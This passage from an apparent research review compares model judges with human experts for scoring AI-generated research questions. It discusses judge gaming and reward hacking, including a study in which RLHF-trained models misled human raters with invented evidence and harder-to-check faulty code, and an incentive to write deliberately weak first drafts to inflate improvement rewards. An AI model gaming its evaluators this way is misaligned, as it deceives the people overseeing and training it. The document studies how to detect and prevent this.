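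The medical reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Differences between proposals accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in scores. With 150 proposals, about 7 points of that would arise by chance, which leaves roughly 20 per cent. If a single review has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* reviews has a reliability of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With *r* at 0.2, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.43, and the average of 14, the number each proposal received, has a reliability of 0.78. A score from two or three experts is therefore a poor guide to the score a larger panel would give. Boudreau and colleagues note that studies of real grant reviewing also routinely find very low agreement.

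A larger panel is not necessarily better. When the researchers ranked the proposals using only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal moved 31.8 places from its position in the full panel's ranking. Shuffling 150 proposals at random would move them about 50 places on average, so the choice of experts made a large difference.

Longer proposals scored higher, but the association was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for other features, such as the numbers of references and figures. This is only a correlation among proposals that differed in many ways. Isolating the effect of length or promotional wording would require experts to score two versions of the same proposal, as model judges did in the tests of padding and confident language.

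### Training on human approval

None of those proposals came from a generator that had learned what its reviewers like. Researchers have studied such generators mainly on tasks that have right answers. The best-known study is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually with a reward model scoring the outputs in place of people.

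The two tasks were answering questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and writing programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on general preferences between chatbots and one based on human ratings of similar answers. For the programs, the reward came from passing the two easiest tests, because people checking code in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

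| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's outputs were hardly more correct. It supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless.

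The results for passages now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage. The generator received only the beginning, which in more than 85 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward could not measure whether its answers were correct.

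When Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preferences experiment with the full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they saw no sign of gaming. Accuracy stayed near chance when they cut the passages again but kept the newer model. They did not count this as gaming because they required accuracy to fall, but a higher reward with no gain in accuracy would also be judge gaming.

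They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human judges. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but did not rerun the programming experiment. The 2024 results therefore show that people can approve more wrong outputs after a model is trained, but not that ordinary training on human approval has this effect.

The repeat experiment suggests that training on approval can work well when the generator can find the right answer and the reward can detect it. Problem formulations may be closer to the faulty version, because neither the generator nor the judge has the information needed to tell whether a question is important. Arguing plausibly that a question is important is then easier than finding one that is.

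### Judges who had worked on the same question

Reviewers with three or even 30 minutes may be easy to mislead because they have so little time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used judges who had spent months on the problem. The researchers gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished conference submissions. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables have changed in character. The agent had six days and a $3,000 budget for model use, plus computing for experiments. Reviewers who had written the original papers then judged the results.

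The reviewers rejected both papers. The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the one on tables scored 1, and the reviewers rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They criticized the choice of data, the writing and conclusions that the evidence did not support. One reviewer said it was a "'proof by example' fallacy" to claim that no useful signal existed after a few failed attempts to find one.

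Model reviewers had raised many of the same objections. The agent's own reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance through repeated rounds of revision. But it was less severe than the experts and listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight. The experts' advantage was therefore mostly in knowing which problems mattered.

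The expert reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model reviewers might have rejected any paper, since neither of the two they saw was good. The experts might have done the same. A stronger test would include a good human-written paper on the same question and hide who wrote each paper.

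The study provides little evidence about formulations because people supplied the questions. The experts did find the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, which shows that a promising start may reveal little about the finished work. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions, but only AI reviewers judged the five resulting papers. The reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality, and nobody compared their scores with human decisions.

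### How the two kinds of judge compare

| | Experts | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Deep on a few topics, including failed attempts that nobody published; may not know a source | Broad, but often unable to find the relevant paper |
| Time per item | About 32 minutes for a proposal in Si and colleagues' study; days for a paper in Kirgis and colleagues' | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Consistency | Low agreement between individuals | Often stable on clear differences, less so on close ones |
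| Cost | $25 for a proposal review in 2024 | From almost nothing to $60 for one commercial review of a paper |
| Exposure to optimization | Usually one round | Thousands of scores in a single training run |

Experts' clearest advantage is that developers rarely optimize against them directly. At $25 per review, having an expert review every idea once in a single pass of Tong and colleagues' training would cost $800,000. Experts therefore rarely face the pressure that exposes a model judge's weaknesses, but that doesn't show they would withstand it.

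Developers can limit the cost of expert scoring by collecting a few thousand expert ratings and training a reward model to imitate them. The generator can then exploit the experts' biases as well as any errors the reward model adds. IntelliAsk, the system that learned to write reviewers' questions, used this approach and showed no clear signs of gaming, but its criteria did not include novelty or importance.

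A varied panel of experts might still be harder to exploit than one model. In the earlier formula for a judge's score, *S* = *Q* + *bP* + *E*, a single model applies the same *b*, the weight given to presentation, every time, while each expert would have a different *b*. If different experts review each item, the generator gains only from the average of these weights. A feature that half of the experts like and the other half dislike equally would not raise the average score.

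However, the medical study suggests that experts can share a bias. Boudreau and colleagues estimated the effect of distance for each reviewer separately and found an average of 1.48 points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 99 per cent of reviewers gave higher scores to proposals further from their own work. A generator trained on such a panel's ratings could raise its scores without making false claims, by proposing topics that few of the members know well.

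### An experiment with experts' own ratings

To test whether experts are harder to mislead than models, researchers would have to train one generator on experts' ratings and another on a model judge's, then compare how much of each generator's gain in ratings reflected better problem formulations. Both generators would start as copies of the same model and write only problem formulations. The experts and the model judge would supply the same number of ratings, perhaps 2,000 each, and researchers would train a separate reward model on each set. They would stop training the generators when both had moved equally far from the original model.

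The experts would have to score new outputs in each of several rounds. Otherwise the generator might find errors in the reward model that no expert shares, and the experiment would test the reward model instead of the experts.

Some experts would take no part in the training. They would score formulations from before and after it without knowing which were which. A separate group of specialists would estimate substance. They would have two hours per formulation, about four times as long as the 2024 reviewers took, to search for existing answers and work out what a new answer would change. They would see every formulation in plain wording and at the same length. For each generator, the amount of gaming would be

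$$G=(S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}})-(V_{\text{after}}-V_{\text{before}})$$

where *S* is the average score from the judge that supplied the ratings and *V* is the specialists' estimate, both in units of their standard deviation before training.

If scores vary as much as they did in 2024, about 110 formulations in each set would detect a change of half a point on the ten-point scale about 80 per cent of the time. With three reviews per formulation, one set from the original model and one from each trained generator would need 990 reviews. At the 2024 rates, these would cost about $25,000 and take 530 hours. The training ratings would add $50,000, and the specialists' work would add 660 hours. Comparing the two values of *G* precisely would require more reviews.

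If *G* were clearly smaller for the generator trained on expert ratings, that would mean experts are harder to mislead under the same pressure. If the two values were similar, experts' apparent resistance would come mainly from how rarely anyone optimizes against them. Ratings from experts who took no part in training would show whether the generator had learned the tastes of particular people or what sways experts across the field. The specialists might share the field's biases too, so researchers would need to pursue a random sample of the questions to check *V*.

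## Whether a better-designed judge closes the gap

Expert ratings cost too much for most training runs, so developers will keep using model judges. Many of the failures described so far involved one judge with one prompt. Better instructions, access to the literature or a panel of models might fix some of them. Design affects how accurate a judge is on a fixed set of ideas, but a judge used to train a generator also has to stay accurate as the generator adapts to it, and researchers have tested that much less often.

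### One sentence in the prompt

Sternlicht and colleagues measured how much a novelty judge's verdicts depend on its set-up. They took ideas from 2026 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. A model picked out the passages where reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality. An idea counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with ratings in the top tenth of its area. Ideas at the opposite extreme on all these points counted as lacking novelty. This gave 154 novel ideas and 145 that lacked novelty, each presented as an abstract without its experimental results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote another 154 ideas, given only the names of research areas.

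Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic served as judges. In one test, each pair contained a novel human idea and a generated one, and two of the prompts were nearly identical. The first told the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which one they had found novel. The second asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. GPT-5.4 picked the human idea in 93.5 per cent of pairs with the first prompt and 40.9 per cent with the second.

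Ties count as failures in those figures, but they explain little of the drop. The published scores imply that with the second prompt GPT-5.4 chose the generated idea in about 49 per cent of pairs and tied in about 10 per cent. It gave different verdicts under the two prompts on 55.8 per cent of pairs. At most one of two conflicting verdicts can be right, so the judge is unstable even if some of the novelty labels are wrong.

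The first prompt may have worked so well because it helped judges recognize human ideas rather than assess novelty. The human idea was the right answer in every one of these mixed pairs, so a judge could score perfectly by picking the abstract that looked like a real conference submission. Compared with the researchers' standard prompt, the first prompt improved all six judges' accuracy on mixed pairs, but on pairs of human ideas it changed no judge's accuracy by more than 1.3 points, with ties counted as half right. The gain on mixed pairs remained when the researchers rewrote every idea in a common format, so any clue to authorship was probably in the content more than the style.

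Testing a judge on human papers would not have revealed the problem. On pairs of human ideas, GPT-5.4 dropped about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6 about 21 when the first prompt was replaced with the second, so GPT-5.4 would have looked like the steadier judge.

Developers usually need to compare generated ideas with each other, and the prompt also affected these comparisons. Sternlicht and colleagues paired ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Changing the prompt altered 13 to 57 per cent of a judge's verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the stronger Claude model's idea in 38.3 per cent of pairs with one prompt and 66.9 per cent with another, though ties count against the stronger model. A reported gain in judged novelty therefore means little unless it holds under several reasonable prompts.

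### More reading and more reasoning

Giving judges related abstracts or more reasoning effort did little to improve their accuracy. Five related abstracts raised a judge's accuracy by at most 16 points, and the gain was significant for only some judges. Reducing reasoning effort from high to low usually changed accuracy little, lowered it by at most 7 points, and raised it for a few judges.

Retrieved papers sometimes led the judge to the wrong verdict. In one case, GPT-5.4 without retrieval rated an idea combining two concepts as novel, as the reviewers had. When it received separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing concepts. GPT-5.4 also made the opposite mistake, correctly describing a generated idea as a broad combination of known parts but approving it because none of the five retrieved papers covered the whole idea. The instructions defined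 novelty in relation to the supplied papers, which probably encouraged both mistakes.

A judge of problem formulations could easily make the second mistake, because five abstracts will rarely cover a question that few people have thought worth asking.

The researchers also tested two systems built specifically to judge novelty, both of which search the literature before giving a verdict. They scored these systems by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "novel" and "not novel". Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right with the share of ideas in the class that the judge finds. On the set that included generated ideas, the novelty checker from AI Scientist-v2, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.772 and cost $82. The same model with a simple prompt and low reasoning effort scored 0.854 and cost $2.59. Across both sets of ideas and both underlying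 models, the cheapest simple prompt beat the specialised systems by 0.08 to 0.29.

Simple cautions in the prompt did help in pairwise comparisons. The standard prompt warned the judge against treating a haphazard chain of common methods as novel. Removing this warning and two other cautions about novelty lowered every judge's accuracy on the mixed pairs by 5 to 13 points, with ties counted as half right. But the same deletion helped some judges when they scored ideas one at a time. The warning is about methods, so a version for formulations would have to describe the usual weak questions instead, such as a small variation on one earlier paper.

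### The best result, and its labels

Claude Opus 4.6 did well at judging single ideas. On the set of novel human ideas and generated ones, it scored 0.889 with the standard prompt and 0.925 with a prompt that didn't define novelty. The scores for the two classes imply that, with the standard prompt, it approved about 4 of the 154 generated ideas and wrongly rejected about 30 of the 154 novel human ones. It was more lenient with weak human ideas, approving about 32 of the 145 that reviewers had faulted.

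So a well-chosen judge can reject nearly all of a generator's ordinary output. This is useful for screening, but it helps a developer little in choosing the best idea from one generator, because nearly all of its ideas receive the same verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote these ideas in a single attempt without feedback from the judge, so they had not been through the selection or training that causes judge gaming.

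Nobody rated all the generated ideas individually. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each was less novel than any of the 154 novel human ideas, and they used an older model to make this likely. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing the sources. In 25 of them, Claude Opus 4.6 had picked the generated idea or failed to choose. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

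That supports the labels well, though the evidence comes from one person. With no disagreements in 25 hard cases, the true rate of wrong labels among such cases could still be as high as 11 per cent. The assumption is also less safe for ideas from stronger generators, the ones developers would want to optimize.

The ideas in this study included their methods, so the scores don't show how well the judges would assess a question alone. Some reviewers praised the problem itself. One wrote that a paper on image quality for robots had defined a completely new research problem. The labels don't separate this from praise for a new technique, but a researcher could use the same review passages to build a smaller test set about problems only.

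### Reluctance to reject

In other benchmarks, judges were much less likely to reject ideas. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, collected 1,381 ideas from 2022 and 2023 ICLR submissions. Each idea consists of a problem statement, an objective and a solution approach. Seven models received the idea with an average of 25 related abstracts and rated its novelty from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). None gave a 1 to any of the 15 test ideas whose correct rating was 1. GPT-5 had the best macro-F1, at only 0.172.

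These results look even worse compared with simple baselines. Guessing each of the five scores equally often would give a macro-F1 of about 0.185. Giving every idea a 3 would be off from the reviewers' score by 0.86 points on average, while the best models were off by 0.93. The models mostly chose 3 or 4, which keeps errors small but makes it hard to tell ideas apart.

The "not novel" labels are somewhat uncertain because of how Schopf and Färber assigned them. They averaged reviewers' scores on two ICLR novelty scales, divided the averages into five bands and attached the rubric's descriptions afterwards. The rubric defines a 1 as an idea whose every part already existed, but reviewers had not said this about the ideas in the lowest band. There could be good reason not to give a 1 to an idea that some reviewers had considered slightly novel. However, the models also did poorly on the second-lowest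 class, where six of the seven had an F1 score of 0.06 or less.

The models' written reasons were much better than their scores. Their explanations covered 86 to 90 per cent of reviewers' points about what was already known and 75 to 86 per cent of their points about what was new. A developer can therefore learn little about whether a judge's scores are right from finding its explanations sensible.

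Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, found similar leniency about methodology. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from ICLR papers, removed the results, and used reviewers' soundness scores to label 641 proposals as sound and 458 as unsound. Twelve models then judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. With a standard prompt, the models approved 74.0 per cent of the unsound proposals on average. A stricter prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

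| Judge and prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 |
| Average of 12, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 25.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 38.6 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The difference in the last column would be 0 for a judge that ignored soundness and 100 for a perfect one. On average, the strict prompt hardly changed it. The models rejected more proposals of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.6 did improve, while GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals.

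The reviewers had seen complete papers, so their soundness scores may have reflected results that the models never saw. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text as the models. The models still approved 64.8 per cent of the proposals that these researchers labelled unsound. The models were better at catching glaring faults. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 per cent to 1 per cent.

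Leniency matters less for selection than these approval rates suggest, because a judge that scores every formulation slightly too high doesn't change which ones make a developer's top ten. But the developer needs the judge to separate good from bad, and the average model was weak at this under both prompts. The approval rates also don't apply to formulations, which have no experimental plan to assess.

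### Telling the judge about style

Developers have tried several fixes aimed specifically at gaming. The table shows how demanding each fix's tests were and whether the fix could work for a new problem formulation.

| Repair | Tested against | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the judge about the writing style | A fixed set of rewrites | Only the text |
| Have several judges debate | Labelled cases, then a generator in training | The abstract of a published paper |
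| Separate the score from the comments | A generator in training | The idea from a published paper |
| Reward judges for informative reports | Fixed changes to written reviews | A second report on the same item |

The first of these is SciStyleExtractor, which Ji and colleagues built to accompany their benchmark of 600 ideas in 15 versions. Given an idea, this small model classifies its style, estimates how far it departs from neutral writing, and identifies what the judge should not reward. For a padded idea, the output might be a note that the extra length is only stylistic and should earn no credit. The developer adds this output to the judge's prompt and leaves the judge unchanged.

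To train the extractor, the researchers ran the judge twice on each text. The teacher run received an ideal description of the style, and the student run received the extractor's description. Training adjusted the extractor to bring the student's scores closer to the teacher's.

| Method, averaged over four judges | Score shift from style (SBI, lower is better) | Recognizes more substance (SRR) | Plain substance beats packaged weakness (AWR) |
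|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Prompt asks the judge to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Style report from a large, untrained model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Style report from the trained extractor | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

Asking the judge to think about style made little difference. A report from a large model without special training led judges to overcorrect, so style affected their scores more than before. The trained extractor did best overall, but it mostly improved the two measures of substance. The average effect of style fell by only about a ninth, and for Qwen3.5-27B without added literature it rose from 0.308 to 0.500.

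The rise in the last column does not by itself show that the judges assess ideas better, because in every pair behind that figure the weak idea is in inflated language and the good idea is in plain language. A judge that had learned to distrust inflated language would get every pair right without assessing the ideas. Llama-3.1-8B may have learned this, as it went from preferring the plain idea in 1 per cent of pairs to 99 per cent when it judged without literature. No pair tests the reverse case, a good idea in inflated language against a weak one in plain language. The second measure is more convincing because some of its pairs differ mainly in substance, although fewer ties may account for part of its gain.

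The extractor needs no reference answer, so developers could retrain it on short research questions. It would help only with presentation, so it would not flag a narrow question in plain wording. No generator was trained against it, either. A generator that lost points for grand language would move toward persuasive features the extractor had not learned to report.

### Judges that debate

Salimi and colleagues' judge compares each idea with a published paper's method. They repaired the judge while a generator was exploiting it. In the final design, two analyst models break the idea and the paper's abstract into their technical parts and challenge each other's comparison. A third model reads the debate and sets the reward.

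The researchers compared designs on 177 cases that seven experts had labelled by majority vote. They cared most about precision, the share of the judge's approvals that are correct, because a false approval trains the generator to repeat whatever fooled the judge. A single call to the judge had a precision of 0.85. A version with one analyst reached 0.906, and the final version reached 1.00 in each of five runs.

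Perfect precision came at a price in recall, the share of true matches that the judge approves. Recall was 0.49 for the single call and 0.30 for the final design, which therefore rejected 70 per cent of the good matches. This slows learning, because a group of attempts that all receive 0 teaches the generator nothing. Suppose that one attempt in five is a true match and the generator makes eight attempts. The chance that at least one of them earns a reward is

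$$1-(1-0.2\times 0.3)^8\approx 39\%$$

compared with 83 per cent for a judge that found every match.

The perfect score also rests on few cases. The published accuracy and recall imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were true matches, and that the final judge approved only about 17 ideas in each run. If its real precision were 0.85, the same as the single call's, it would get 17 out of 17 right about 6 per cent of the time. A version with three analysts had a precision of 0.962, or roughly one wrong approval per run. Salimi and colleagues had also refined more than 50 prompting strategies on these same cases, and the winner of such a search usually scores higher on the cases used to choose it than on new ones.

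The 177 cases included outputs that had fooled earlier judges, so they were a good test of known tricks, but they could not contain tricks that a generator could find only by training against the final judge. The researchers did use that judge in training, and outside experts rated the resulting ideas higher, which is better evidence than the precision figure. Having experts label a new sample of ideas that the judge approved late in training would show whether its precision had held.

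The greater difficulty is that problem formulations have no published abstract to match. The analysts would have to argue about whether a question is important, with no reference that could show either of them to be wrong. The judge that Salimi and colleagues modelled on a conference reviewer reached a precision of 0.90, but it was the one that led to new exploits.

### Separating the score from the comments

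A judge often gives both a score and advice, and a generator could learn to please it by repeating the advice. *DeepInnovator* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for scoring and advice. The generator reads a digest of the papers that a published paper cites, writes a research idea, and revises it after a comment model points out weaknesses. A reward model then scores the old and new versions against the published paper's real idea. The reward for each revision is the difference between the two scores.

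Separating the generator from the reward model keeps the reward model's reasons out of the generator's input, which removes one way for it to learn what scores well. But training still pushes the generator toward whatever the reward model scores highly. Fan and colleagues found that length affected the scores despite the separation, and they had to penalize ideas shorter than 3,000 or longer than 5,000 characters.

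Rewarding improvement also creates a new opening. If *s*(*y*ₖ) is the score of version *k*, and the reward model gives each version the same score whenever it appears, the rewards over *K* revisions add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(y_k)-s(y_{k-1})\big]=s(y_K)-s(y_0)$$

All the intermediate scores cancel, so the generator can increase the total by writing either a better final version or a worse first draft. Fan and colleagues show that later versions usually beat the first, but a weak first draft, whether deliberate or accidental, would produce the same pattern. Rewarding only the final score would remove the incentive to write a weak first draft.

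The final ideas did improve. Five models voted on ideas from the generator before and after training, and the trained version won 81 per cent of comparisons for novelty and 93 per cent for effectiveness. More usefully, experts in law, education and biotechnology, three fields absent from the training data, preferred the trained generator to the untrained one for novelty in 32 of 40 decided comparisons, and to GPT-4o in 24 of 41. For feasibility, they preferred it to GPT-4o in only 9 of 35.

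These results support the training method as a whole, which also included the literature digest and the comparison with a real idea. The main experiments don't include a single model that both scores and comments, so they don't show how much separating the two roles contributed. The task is closer to problem formulation than the debate study's, because the generator receives no question and has to choose a problem itself. But the reward still depends on the idea from a published paper, and it scores the problem and the method together.

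### Rewarding judges for information

Economists and computer scientists have worked on a related problem, which is how to get honest reports when nobody can check them. Their solution, called peer prediction, scores one person's report by how well it helps predict another person's report on the same item. A simple version for approve-or-reject verdicts is

$$A = P(\text{agree on the same item}) - P(\text{agree on different items})$$

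Suppose two judges each approve half of all formulations and agree on 80 per cent of them. Their verdicts on two different formulations would match half the time by chance, so *A* is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A judge that approves everything would match the second judge half the time whether their verdicts were on the same formulation or different ones, so it would score 0. This rule would therefore give no credit for the indiscriminate approval that some models showed in SoundnessBench.

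For written reviews, researchers can replace agreement with mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. If *X* and *Y* are two independent reviews and *f* is any way of rewriting the first without looking at the paper again, then

$$I(f(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

Padding or polishing a review can't add information about what the other reviewer found, so on average it can't raise the exact score. In 2024, Shengwei Xu, Yuxuan Lu, Grant Schoenebeck and Yuqing Kong used a language model to estimate this score for academic reviews. Their estimate was more robust to rewording and lengthening than a GPT-4o judge's scores were.

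The method is attractive for problem formulations because it needs only a second opinion. Its weakness is that two judges with the same bias will predict each other very well. If both approve questions that look like research gaps, they might agree 95 per cent of the time, and *A* would rise to 0.45. Models from different companies can share such errors, as Zhou found with wrong answers in mathematics. The second report would have to come from someone who makes different mistakes, such as a specialist who has tried to answer similar questions.

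Researchers could also measure the agreement between two reports that remains after adjusting for the formulation's length, tone and claims of novelty. This would remove the effect of presentation only for the features they thought to include.

The method also scores the review rather than the formulation. It could help a developer choose or train a better judge, but the generator would still train against that judge's scores and could exploit any remaining errors.

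### A test with a generator that adapts

To test a repaired judge, researchers would have to train two generators of problem formulations from the same starting model, one against an ordinary judge and the other against the repaired one. The repaired judge could combine a style report with a separate score for breadth and a limit on length, none of which needs a published answer. It would see only the formulation, without a method.

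The researchers would save samples at three points in training, with both generators equally far from the starting model each time. Specialists would then estimate each question's value from a plainly worded version, without knowing which generator wrote the question or when.

To count as a success, the repaired judge should lead to better questions by the specialists' estimates, and this advantage should last to the final sample. If the advantage appeared early and then disappeared, the repair would only have delayed the gaming. A smaller gap between the judge's scores and the specialists' estimates would not be enough. A judge that rejected almost everything would also produce a small gap, because its generator would learn very little.

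There would be seven samples, including one from the starting model. If each contained 110 formulations, the number suggested for the experiment on experts' ratings, and each formulation took two hours to assess, the specialists would need about 1,540 hours. That covers only one training run for each judge. Zhou's experiment with Gemma showed clear inflation in only three of five runs, so the researchers should repeat the training several times. To limit the time needed, the specialists could assess only the final samples from the repeats.

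Best-of-*n* selection is a first step that needs fewer resources. The researchers would generate several hundred formulations, use each judge to select the top-rated one from groups of 4, 16 and 64, and have the specialists compare the selected formulations with random ones from the same groups. If the repaired judge's selections got no better as the groups grew, training against it would be hard to justify.
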